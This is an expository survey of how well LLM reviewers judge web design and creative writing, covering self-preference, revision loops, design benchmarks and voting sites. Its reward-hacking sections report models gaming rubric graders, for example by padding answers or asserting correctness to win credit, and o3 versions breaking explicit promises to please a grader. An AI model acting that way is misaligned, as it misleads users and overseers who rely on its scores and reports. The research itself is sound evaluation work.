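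For design or fiction, shared taste matters more than a model's ability to recognise its own work. A generator makes pages in the style its training favoured, and a reviewer with the same training will tend to reward that style whether or not it recognises the author. A failing test exposes a mistake in code, but if both models rate a bland page highly, only people who dislike it can expose the problem.

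### What reduces self-approval

Putting the reviewer in a fresh session is the easiest remedy, and it deals with the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. The harness should present the work as something to be graded, not ask for an opinion as a follow-up to making it. The evidence that a fresh session improves the review overall is weaker. Song first reported that a fresh session clearly beat a single review in the original session, then withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from only one of three runs. A fresh session also doesn't change the model's knowledge or taste.

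Instructions and extra reasoning don't seem to fill that gap. In *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a prompt reminding Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference corrected none of its biased choices between news summaries. Altering the model's internal activations corrected up to 97% of them, but those settings also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which it had rightly preferred its own summary. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, giving GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 more room to reason did not reduce their ratios.

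Hiding the author's name probably does little either, since revealing it has only a small effect. Rewriting the work in a neutral style hides authorship better and is reasonable when a judge is checking facts. It makes no sense when the judge has to grade the style, because having another model redesign a bakery page or rewrite a story changes what is being graded.

A reviewer from another model family has less in common with the generator. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, drops any judge from the same company as the model under test. Switching to a sibling model isn't enough. Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failure by its relative gpt-oss-120B as one by an unrelated model. According to Żatuchin, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favoured related models by 3.4 to 8.4 points even on panels where no judge scored its own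 output.

The new reviewer also has to be good at the task. GPT-5 approved 38% of its own failures on code, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved about 17% of unrelated models' failures. Claude might therefore be the better reviewer for GPT-5's code, although GPT-5 is the more accurate judge overall. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-5's failures are probably harder to spot than the average model's. Llama 4 Scout is also unrelated to GPT-5, but it approved 68% of unrelated models' failures and would almost certainly review GPT-5's code worse than GPT-5 would.

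A mixed panel is safer than a single judge when a team doesn't know which judge to trust. When Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 to 4.18. Four of the five votes came from other companies' models, so most of the remaining excess can't be GPT-5 favouring its own code. The excess suggests that GPT-5's bugs are harder for all the judges to find. On IFEval, where there was already little self-preference, the panel made no clear difference.

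As with the panels in the Indian-language study, combining models doesn't remove a preference they all share. In Laurito and colleagues' data, a panel of all five models would have confidently chosen GPT-4's product descriptions, which people preferred only about a third of the time. Of the remedies here, only human sign-off could have caught this. It is most useful on work the reviewer has approved, because a model that favors its own work errs by approving it.

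A person doesn't have to check every approved page. If one in ten were bad, a random sample of 30 would contain at least one bad page about 96% of the time ($1 - 0.9^{30}$). A sample with no bad pages therefore makes a rate that high unlikely, although it can't rule out a rate of one in fifty. The person should judge each page before reading the reviewer's verdict, because a persuasive explanation could sway them toward the model's taste.

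## What happens when work is revised until the reviewer approves

A sample of approved pages can show how often a reviewer errs, but that error rate applies only to pages made in the same way. A reviewer's error can raise or lower a page's score, so a process that keeps the highest-scoring page, or revises a page until it passes, favours pages the reviewer overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when optimisation raises a score without improving what the score is meant to measure.

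### Choosing the best of ten drafts

Suppose a generator makes ten separate drafts of the bakery page, and the team keeps the one with the highest score. The reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.55 with true quality, which here means the average opinion of a large group of suitable people. If score and quality are both normally distributed (and jointly so), a draft that scores $s$ standard deviations above average has an expected quality of $0.55s$. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected quality of the chosen draft is

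$$0.55 \times 1.54 \approx 0.85$$

If the average draft deserves a 6 and the standard deviation is one point, the chosen page scores about 7.5 but deserves about 6.9. Selection has improved the page, but almost half of the apparent gain is error. With 100 drafts, the score rises by 2.51 standard deviations and quality by 1.38, so the chosen page is better, but the reviewer also overrates it by more.

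A correlation of 0.55 may be optimistic. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between GPT-5.5's scores and human reviewers' scores for 100 conference papers, half with clearly low human scores and half with clearly high ones. Such papers are easier to rank than ten drafts from one generator. With a correlation of 0.2, choosing the highest-scored of ten drafts would raise quality by only about 0.3 standard deviations on average.

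*Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that quality keeps rising with the number of drafts when the reviewer's errors are normally distributed, but can peak and then fall when extreme errors are common enough. A very high score is then more likely to be a mistake than a sign of an excellent page. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this rise and fall in accuracy on school mathematics problems.

### Why revision can do worse than selection

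*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that choosing among drafts can only return something the generator already produces. If one draft in a thousand has a feature that fools the reviewer, only about 1% of batches of ten will contain such a draft. In a revision loop, the generator reads the reviewer's reasons and revises a draft the reviewer has already scored. If a sentence about the founder's grandmother raises the originality score, the generator can keep it and add another, so the reviewer's errors accumulate from round to round.

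Revision can also produce a page better than any of the ten drafts, because the reviewer can identify a fault that all ten share. The result depends largely on whether fixing a fault is easier for the generator than satisfying the reviewer without fixing it.

### Scores and human ratings over several rounds

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this early on with 23 college application essays. One model acted as both author and judge, revising each essay five times against a rubric for grammar, depth, detail and style. Three people graded each version by the same rubric, and no grader saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

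With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For the other qualities, the human scores levelled off after one revision or fell in later rounds. GPT-4 also overrated its revisions, but the human scores were still rising at the end.

Much of the problem seems to have come from the author and judge sharing a history. When GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between model and human scores was also not statistically significant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Both models are old, but these results are another reason to grade every draft in a fresh session.

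Much of the later evidence consists of the reviewer's own scores. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), scores from five editor models rose every round, most after the first critique. *HLER* (2026), a system that writes economics papers, raised its reviewer's average score from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10. Clarity gained 2.1 points and novelty only 0.3, which is plausible because rewriting can clarify an argument more easily than it can add a new idea. But a reviewer's own scores can't show whether readers would prefer the final versions.

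Li and colleagues had models revise papers in response to LLM reviews. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 4.99 to 5.29 for human-written papers and from 5.37 to 5.80 for model-written ones. For 22 papers, two annotators then checked by hand the criticisms that had appeared in reviews of the original but not in reviews of the revision, excluding those that rewriting could not fix, such as requests for new experiments. The revisions had addressed only 81 (47%) of the remaining 174 criticisms. The other 93 were missing from the new reviews even though the problems were still in the papers.

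Rewording alone can also raise a score. When Li and colleagues had a model polish 40% of the text of human-written papers while preserving the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

Inconsistent reviews are especially harmful when a loop continues until the reviewer approves. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves a bad page 10% of the time, and its errors are independent from round to round. Even if the page never improves, its chance of approval is 41% within five rounds ($1 - 0.9^5$) and 79% within fifteen. If a second reviewer with the same error rate and independent errors must confirm each approval, the chance within fifteen rounds falls to 14%.

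Other loops may never end. Some human-written papers about the risks and limitations of AI still had low scores after five revisions, with GPT-5.5's average falling from 5.00 to 4.75. Human reviewers had accepted several of these papers. A loop therefore needs a maximum number of rounds, after which a person looks at the work.

Revising in response to a critic can also improve the qualities the critic sees while making others worse. In the web page experiment by Sansford and colleagues, where the critique started from a screenshot, the smallest generator's score for appearance rose from 6.16 to 6.80 over three rounds, while its score for code quality fell from 4.92 to 4.76. The two Claude generators improved on both scores.

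### What models exploit when they train on rubric scores

Training puts much more pressure on a reviewer than a few rounds of revision do. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Over hundreds of steps, a small weakness in the grading can change how the model answers everything.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120B as the judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then regraded the answers. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with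 gpt-oss-120B. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something it should have stated, or mentioned the right topic without making the required point.

The stronger judge could not make up for a poor rubric. When given the rubric, the panel's models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving things out.

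*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of a similar failure to the aggregation rule, a weighted sum under which an answer could miss the decisive advice and make up the points with easy additions. Training raised Qwen3-4B's medical rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Cutting answers by 42% did not restore the score on the physicians' criteria, so length wasn't the main cause.

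The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this rule, training raised the rubric score to 35.0, while the physicians' score ended at 36.8, which is better than 26.0 but still far below the untrained model's score.

They could see the problem before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and rescoring them. The table shows how many points the scores changed. A harmless paraphrase changed either score by about one point.

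| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A team can test its own reviewer by scoring a good bakery page, then scoring one copy with an empty slogan added and another with the allergen information removed. If the slogan raises the score more than the missing information lowers it, the generator has an incentive to write slogans.

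A cruder exploit appears in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where models earned credit by asserting that their answers were correct or met the rubric. The researchers searched for such phrases, then had a model regrade the flagged answers and told it not to reward the claims alone. Late in one run, all eight answers to the same prompt received full marks in 41% of cases, so the rubric no longer gave a way to rank them. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some parts of a rubric's score fell while the total rose, which is a good reason to record the score for each criterion separately.

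Models made the final comparisons in both *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the work by Mahmoud and colleagues, even where physicians had written the criteria. The comparisons are good evidence that the training score became misleading, but they don't show how patients or doctors would rate the answers.

### When the generator acts on what the grader wants

A generator might also learn a general habit of working out what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They further trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Each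 copy was then given coding tasks it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 other coding evaluations, later versions also tended to favor the grader over users or developers more than earlier versions did, although the strength of the trend varied.

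These tests covered coding style and honesty, not taste. But a generator with this habit might fit its work to the reviewer before receiving any critique, especially if its prompt includes the grading rubric, as it did in Anthropic's harness. As long as the reviewer's grades match the customers' preferences, nobody could tell from the pages alone whether the generator had done this.

### Where optimisation improved human ratings

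Some favourable evidence comes from human ratings of stories. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Two annotators then rated stories and other long texts for 60 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one. The trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with the original, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% range of 55% to 80%. It performed about as well as a model three times its size.

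The annotators liked the trained model's distinctive voice but found its prose overloaded and noticed contradictory details. The researchers had already seen that rewarding good qualities produced purple prose and had added a penalty for it, but the penalty evidently didn't eliminate it.

Unlike the medical rubrics, this one listed ten kinds of fault alongside six strengths, with more points available for faults. The run was also short, at 160 steps. Either difference might explain the better result, but the study didn't test them separately. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges without a rubric also preferred the model trained on writing in at least 98% of pairs. Since LLM judges tend to like model-written text, the smaller human study deserves more weight.

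Human evaluations also give some support to revision without training. The essay ratings collected by Pan and colleagues improved at first even with GPT-3.5, and Li and colleagues' annotators confirmed 81 repairs. Revising after the first critique is often worthwhile, even when the benefit is gone by the fifth.

### When to stop and who should choose

The simplest stopping rule is a small fixed number of rounds, which fits the evidence that the first round usually brings the largest gain. *From Harm to Help* (2025) also found that improvement typically levelled off by the second or third round, and that results were mixed on open-ended tasks without clear errors to correct. A fixed limit can still end revision before a good idea appears.

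Another rule is to accept a revision only if a judge prefers it to the current version. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), revising without a judge made answers longer, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. With the acceptance rule, the fourth version beat the original in every comparison. The rule stops answers from getting worse as they are revised, but if the judge prefers empty slogans, the loop will keep accepting them.

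Waiting for the reviewer's own score to fall is an unreliable way to decide when to stop. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the judge's score was highest at or near the end, after the panel's score had peaked. They found a better signal in the trained model's probabilities. The model is given the rubric and writes answers, and the method measures how much less likely the same answers would be without the rubric. This gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

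A held-out reviewer, whose scores the generator never uses, can also show when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the held-out reviewer every 20 steps. The held-out score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

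Yang and colleagues also tried leaving a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of each training step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. On science questions, this raised the average held-out score late in training from 50.4% to as much as 57.4%. But the run that used all the criteria had peaked at 67.5%, so keeping the model from that point would have helped more.

A held-out reviewer can still be misled in the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma 3 12B was trained on its own approval of its mathematics answers. In one run, the share of answers it approved rose from 65% to 81%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. The share of wrong answers approved by an unrelated Qwen judge rose from 35% to 62%. Approval did not rise in two of the five runs. A checker that solved each problem before seeing the answer wrongly approved only about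 0.5%.

No reviewer can work out the correct design for a bakery page in advance. A team could instead ask a held-out reviewer to compare the final page with the first draft, without showing it the rubric or critiques. The same kind of comparison exposed the decline in the medical answers.

Occasional expert checks can correct the reviewer as well as stop the process. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. Training against a weak grader alone achieved 8% of the improvement possible with the expert grading everything. They then had the expert grade 100 stories every 50 steps, and paused training to update the grader's rubric when the expert's scores fell clearly, which achieved up to 35%. Training the grader on the expert's written comments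 achieved about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert gradings than full expert supervision. They also found that over-optimisation was hard to reverse, which is another reason to keep earlier versions.

People can then choose among the saved versions, as Rajasekaran did when preferring middle versions to final ones. But one person may not choose much better than the reviewer. In the poem study described earlier, the average correlation between two poets was about 0.33, which implies a correlation of about 0.57 ($\sqrt{0.33}$) between one poet and the shared opinion of a large group. Someone with that correlation choosing among ten independent drafts would gain 0.88 standard deviations, barely more than the reviewer's 0.85. Choosing by the average of three such people's ratings would gain about 1.19.

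The stronger argument for having people choose is that the generator has not spent several rounds adapting to them. Ye and Benton found that the grader's agreement with the expert fell during training, and a page reviewer's correlation of 0.55 on first drafts could similarly fall over rounds of revision. For the bakery, two or three people could compare the first draft, a middle version and the last one in random order, without seeing the scores or round numbers.

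## How well reviewers judge visual and interface design

The example of ten bakery drafts assumed a reviewer whose scores correlate at 0.55 with true quality. Leading models come close to that on real web pages, which is about as well as another professional designer would do. They are much worse at identifying what is wrong with a page, which is the part of a review the generator needs.

The most detailed evidence comes from AUV-Bench, a September 2026 benchmark. Deng and colleagues used it to test 12 models on scoring pages, diagnosing and repairing defects, and building new pages.

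### Scoring a whole page

Three designers scored each of the benchmark's 1,395 working web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including colour, typography, layout and the fit between images and text. The researchers recruited 51 designers and dropped seven who had given every page the same extreme score. All 44 who remained had at least three years of professional experience and had studied the same 40 example pages before scoring.

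The seven leading models' scores had rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.57 with the designers' average. The designers also disagreed a lot with one another, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.37. By the formula used earlier to compare a rater with an average, a further designer's scores would have a correlation of just under 0.5 with the average of these three, slightly below the leading models' range. Four smaller open models had correlations of 0.05 to 0.45, and a model trained specifically to judge the look of images had a correlation of only 0.13.

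The researchers used GPT-5.4 as the judge for the page-building task. It had a similar rank correlation, but it scored pages 0.81 points higher on average than the designers did, and its scores were too high on all eight qualities. The researchers fitted a curve for each quality to convert the judge's score into the score designers would probably give. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 0.95 points to 0.61. A team could fit similar curves using its anchor set.

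### Finding a known defect

Deng and colleagues tested diagnosis by inserting one to six defects into each of 660 pages, following 13 rules. A defect might be a heading bolder than its neighbours or a card with rounder corners than the others in its row. The model saw the original and the damaged page in random order. It had to pick the damaged one, name every principle the defects broke (typography, layout, spacing, style consistency or colour) and mark every affected region. A diagnosis counted as complete only if all three parts were right, with no false alarms.

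| Model | Picked the damaged page | Complete diagnosis | Successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.1% | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 19.4% | 65.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 83.8% | 15.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 79.5% | 9.4% | 54.7% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 79.6% | 4.1% | 45.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 81.2% | 2.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 60.8% | 0.9% | 34.2% |

A complete diagnosis is a strict standard, since a developer could still use a critique that named the right heading but marked its position loosely. But the test was in one respect easier than a reviewer's normal job, because the model could compare each page with an undamaged version. Claude Opus 5 completed 37% of diagnoses on pages with one defect, 14% on pages with two or three, and under 2% on pages with four to six. A reviewer is therefore likely to miss something on a draft with many faults, even when it correctly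 rejects the draft. The results mostly concern typography, which accounted for 713 of the 1,209 defects; 39 involved colour.

The researchers also had two Qwen models score the damaged pages on the usual scale from 1 to 5. The overall score did not change for 83.5% of pages with Qwen3.7-Plus and 86.4% with Qwen3.8-Max. Even when the defect was in the typography, Qwen3.8-Max lowered its typography score by an average of only 0.08 points. Many of the defects were mild, and the designers scored only the undamaged pages, so we don't know how far their own scores would have fallen.

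This insensitivity is a problem for a revision loop that compares scores between rounds, because the generator could fix or introduce such a defect without changing the score. When Qwen3.8-Max was shown both versions and told that one was damaged, it identified the damaged page about 80% of the time. A reviewer should therefore compare the new draft directly with the previous one rather than rely on two separate scores.

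### From critique to repair

In the repair task, each model received the damaged page, its source code and the model's own diagnosis, and then wrote a patch. The patch had to fix every inserted defect without removing content or making unnecessary changes elsewhere.

The researchers compared three models' repairs with and without the diagnosis. When the model had picked the right page and named the right principles, the diagnosis raised the repair success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 17.2 for Kimi-K3 and 24.2 for Qwen3.8-Max. Wrong diagnoses helped much less, and for Kimi-K3 they lowered the success rate by 17.5 points. A reviewer that lists every possible fault can therefore do harm. It would be safer to make the reviewer point to evidence for each fault and leave out any it can't support.

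Grok 4.6 completed only 2.9% of its diagnoses but repaired 70% of the pages. Access to the source code probably explains much of this gap, because a heading with a different weight from its neighbours is easy to spot in the code. Without the screenshots, Kimi-K3's success rate fell only from 57.3% to 53.8%, but Qwen3.8-Max's fell from 54.7% to 25.3%. A reviewer should read the code as well as look at the page. A script may be even better for defects like these, since the benchmark's own checks are programs.

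*UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of critiques more directly. Eight models explored web pages in a browser and wrote usability reports, and the same coding agent then repaired each page using each report. The average score rose from 3.27 to between 3.41 and 3.49, depending on the reviewer, so the best and worst reviewers were only 0.08 points apart. Different reviewers' reports worked best for different types of page. GPT-5.4 Mini assigned the scores, and it may have missed some of the improvement if it is as insensitive to small changes as the Qwen models were.

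### High win rates for average pages

When models in AUV-Bench built pages from written requirements, a judge preferred Kimi-K3's pages in 79.5% of comparisons with other models' pages. But Kimi-K3 averaged only 3.18 out of 5 on the scale adjusted to match designers' scores, and the seven leading models all scored between 2.78 and 3.18.

The two results are compatible because a win rate depends on the opponents. Five of the 12 models were weak, and one of them won only 1.4% of its comparisons. In a separate test with only the seven leading models, Kimi-K3's win rate was 65.9%. The adjustment also pulls scores towards the middle, because GPT-5.4's scores predict designers' scores only moderately well. Even for a page that GPT-5.4 rates highly, the best estimate of the designers' score is not far above average. The adjusted scores are good evidence that the typical page was ordinary, but they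 don't rule out some excellent pages.

That separate test used Claude Code, a coding agent that lets a model write and edit a page over many steps. The adjusted scores rose for three models and fell for four, ending between 3.03 and 3.13. More chances to edit did not reliably produce better-looking pages. The setup had no separate reviewer with a design rubric, so it does not test Anthropic's loop.

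### What a detailed rubric adds

*FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most favourable recent result. Eleven models designed multi-screen apps in Figma, a professional design program, and designers compared the results in pairs without knowing which model had made them. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored the same designs, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

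| How the judges scored | Agreement with designers' choices |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 65.6% |
| Six broad qualities | 71.2% |
| 22 criteria with every level described | 76.6% |

Many of these comparisons were easy because the models differed so much. The models' win rates in the designers' votes ranged from 78% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Based on ratings calculated from those votes, always choosing the higher-rated model's design, without looking at either one, would be right about 69% of the time. The judges' overall scores did worse than this, and the full rubric did about 7 points better.

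The rubric describes the visible consequences of each score. For unused space, a design gets 3 if the white space suits the content, and 0 if gaps separate the content so badly that people can't browse it. The judge must grade a defect by its effect on the user, without counting the same effect twice. Only one of the 22 criteria, worth 2 of the 53 points, covers overall polish and appeal, and most of the others concern faults that a judge can point to.

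*WebVR* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with design experts more often when given a checklist written for the particular page. The judges decided which of two pages better reproduced a page shown in a video. With access to the code and a recording, three judges agreed with the experts 64% of the time on average. The checklist raised this to 87%, and the best judge, Kimi-K2.5, reached 96%. The test had only 50 cases, and judging resemblance to a reference is much less subjective than judging beauty.

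Older results were less encouraging. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 654 pairs of web applications, with ties allowed. The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched the expert verdict 70% of the time, compared with 85% for a person. Its agreement was only 61% when it scored the two applications separately. Extra guidance in the prompt hardly helped when judges compared two pages directly. The large gains from FigmaEval's rubric came when judges scored each design alone, without a second page for comparison.

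Letting an agent operate the applications did not help in the 2025 study either. The best version of the reviewer matched the experts 61% of the time, because mistakes in planning and running the tests accumulated. It also failed to recognise that two applications could meet the same requirement in different ways. Agents have improved a lot since then, so a team should repeat this comparison before ruling out a browser-using reviewer.

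### Critiques that suit the judge

A reviewer agent also has to write useful criticism, and LLM judges disagree about which criticism is useful. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) collected 1,227 photographs from an online forum where people ask for feedback, and nine models wrote critiques of them. For a sample of 100 photographs, four judges chose between a model's critique and a person's without knowing which was which. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's critique.

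| Judge | InternVL3-8B | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 31B, shorter critiques | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 91% | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 84% | 63% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 79% | 60% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 67% | 46% | 85% |

The judges disagreed on whether the human critiques were better than those from the small InternVL model. Critique length also affected their preferences. The human critiques averaged 54 words, while the models' averages ranged from 101 to 151 words when the researchers asked for 50 to 150. When the researchers asked for 30 to 60 words, Claude Opus 5 switched from preferring Gemma's critiques to preferring the human ones. All four judges still preferred GPT-5.5's critiques at the shorter length.

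This evidence favours the strongest models, but no photographer chose between the critiques. Two people rated only how similar the critiques were in substance and, like the LLM judges, found that most pairs had little in common. The human critics were selective. They mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, while each model mentioned it in at least 97%, and the models also raised most other topics far more often. A judge may reward this completeness, but a photographer who needs to know the one thing that spoils the picture may not.

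The researchers also had models write critiques without the photograph, using only its title and the owner's description. These critiques were almost as similar in topic to the human ones as critiques written with the photograph, with scores around 0.6 and an average difference of 0.03. Seeing the photograph made more difference for the strongest models, raising the score by 0.09 for Kimi-K2.6. Criticism can therefore sound relevant without depending on the image. A team can test its own reviewer by withholding the screenshot and checking how much of the critique stays the same.

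LLM judges of generated images show a similar gap between the verdict and the reasons for it. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) found a correlation of 0.46 between GPT-4o's overall ratings and people's. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended heavily on whether the requested objects were present, which had little connection with people's overall preferences. Models also struggled to recognise impossible human bodies, which people spot easily. Those models are old, but a newer result is not much better. In 66.5% of the image tasks in *Modality Maturity Index* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters agreed on whether the output was correct. Chance agreement would be around 50%.

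### What public votes measure

Large voting sites collect far more human judgements than any study of designers does. One such site, Design Arena, had about 5.3 million users in August 2026, according to an estimate in *Design Arena* by Sacra, a market research firm. A visitor enters a request, four anonymous models each produce a design, and the visitor chooses between the designs two at a time.

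Design Arena's *Methodology* uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $s$ such that

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The site converts a model's strength $s$ into a rating of $400 \log_{10}(s)$, so a model rated 100 points above another should beat it in about 64% of their comparisons. The site counts every vote equally and filters none out.

Such ratings are useful for choosing a generator because they combine the choices of many people judging responses to their own requests. Like the win rates in AUV-Bench, they don't show whether a page is good enough to publish. They also don't show what voters liked. According to Epoch AI, success on *Text Arena (Coding)*, a similar site formerly called WebDev Arena, can depend on anything needed for an appealing application that works as the user intended. A voter may therefore reject a page because a button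 is broken or because the voter dislikes its colors.

In WebDevJudge, Li and colleagues checked how well user votes from WebDev Arena match expert opinion. Two experts re-examined 100 pairs of pages and matched the original voter only 53% of the time, or 77% with ties excluded. The experts had to infer what each voter had wanted from the request, which the voter already knew. The experts agreed with each other 65% of the time, or 91% without ties. When they used a rubric written for each request, their agreement rose to 92% even with ties. The rubric specified what to count, so the increase doesn't show that they came to like the same pages.

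The wording of the question can also change the answer. *UI-Bench* (2025) asked experts which of two websites they would be more likely to deliver to a client, and *Design Anything, Design at Scale* (2026) asked designers nearly the same question. A designer might prefer the more unusual page but still deliver the safer one.

Design Arena's sources of revenue are another reason to compare several rankings. Sacra estimates that the site's revenue was running at $60 million a year in July 2026, mostly from AI developers that pay for private evaluations and preference data. The companies whose models it ranks are also its main customers, though that doesn't show that the public rankings are biased.

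### Separating faults from preferences

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) had 28 creative professionals judge AI-made web pages, apps, images and videos. The professionals agreed well when text was unreadable or the visual hierarchy was broken. Once work was technically competent, their rankings depended more on personal taste. One professional found an advertising image "editorial and stylish", while another thought it looked cheap. The same pattern may explain why the designers in the study by Peng and colleagues agreed so little about screens made by two strong models.

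It would be convenient if some qualities were entirely a matter of fault and others entirely a matter of taste. AUV-Bench's human ratings don't divide that neatly, because agreement was similar on all eight qualities, with an alpha between 0.33 for colour and 0.43 for layout. Each quality includes some of both. For the bakery page, a rubric could separate them like this:

| Quality | Fault to report | Preference to leave open |
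|---|---|---|
| Colour | Text contrast below the accessibility minimum of 4.5 to 1 | Warm or cool colours |
| Typography | Two headings of equal rank in different sizes | A traditional or a modern typeface |
| Layout | A photograph covering the opening hours | A dense page or a sparse one |
| Images | A stretched photograph of the bread | A large photograph or several small ones |

Some design rules look objective but are conventions that don't suit every page. AUV-Bench's design guidelines recommend spacing in multiples of 8 pixels and no more than five similar items in a group. Both rules are sensible for business software, but a good bakery page could break both. Most of the benchmark's inserted defects are easier to defend as faults because one element departs from a pattern set by the rest of the page. Even then, a designer might deliberately give a single button a different colour to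 mark the main action.

Finding faults is still useful in late 2026. Huang and colleagues used the FigmaEval rubric and found excessive empty space in 70% of runs, overlapping elements in 55%, and cut-off or overflowing content in 54%. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.8-9B, on 1,485 examples in which Claude Opus 5 had found and repaired inserted defects. In 100 comparisons, designers preferred the trained model's work 90 times and the original model's twice. Training a model to repair faults can therefore lead to designs that people clearly prefer, at least when the model is a weak generator.

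Preferences are harder to automate, but a team can measure some things related to them without asking a judge for its taste. *Design Creativity Bench* (2026) first uses yes-or-no criteria to check that a design does what the brief asks. It then calculates originality by comparing the design with those that other companies' models made for the same brief:

$$\text{originality} = \text{average of } (1 - S)$$

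Here $S$ is the similarity between two designs. The score could help a reviewer notice that a bakery page looks like every other model's bakery page, which wouldn't appear in a list of faults. It doesn't measure whether a different design is better, so a page of lime-green text on black would probably score well.

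## How well reviewers judge creative writing

A reviewer agent can improve a web page by finding faults such as overlapping text, but a story can be free of obvious faults and still be dull. A judge of creative writing therefore often has to choose between two competent texts. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li et al., 2026) tested how well models make that choice.

### Choosing between two competent texts

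The benchmark WritingPreferenceBench first appeared in October 2025 and contains 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs in Chinese. The texts cover 51 kinds of writing, from fairy tales and poems to slogans and cover letters. Twenty models wrote them, and an automatic screen removed about 15% for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the request.

Eleven trained annotators then scored texts from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant original and good enough to publish. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The texts in each remaining pair should differ mostly in creativity, style and emotional effect.

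Fourteen general-purpose LLMs chose the better text in each pair. The study also tested seven reward models, which developers train to predict which outputs people prefer. Four are sequence classifiers, which score each text directly, and three are generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose. The table shows how often some of these judges picked the text the annotators preferred.

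| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
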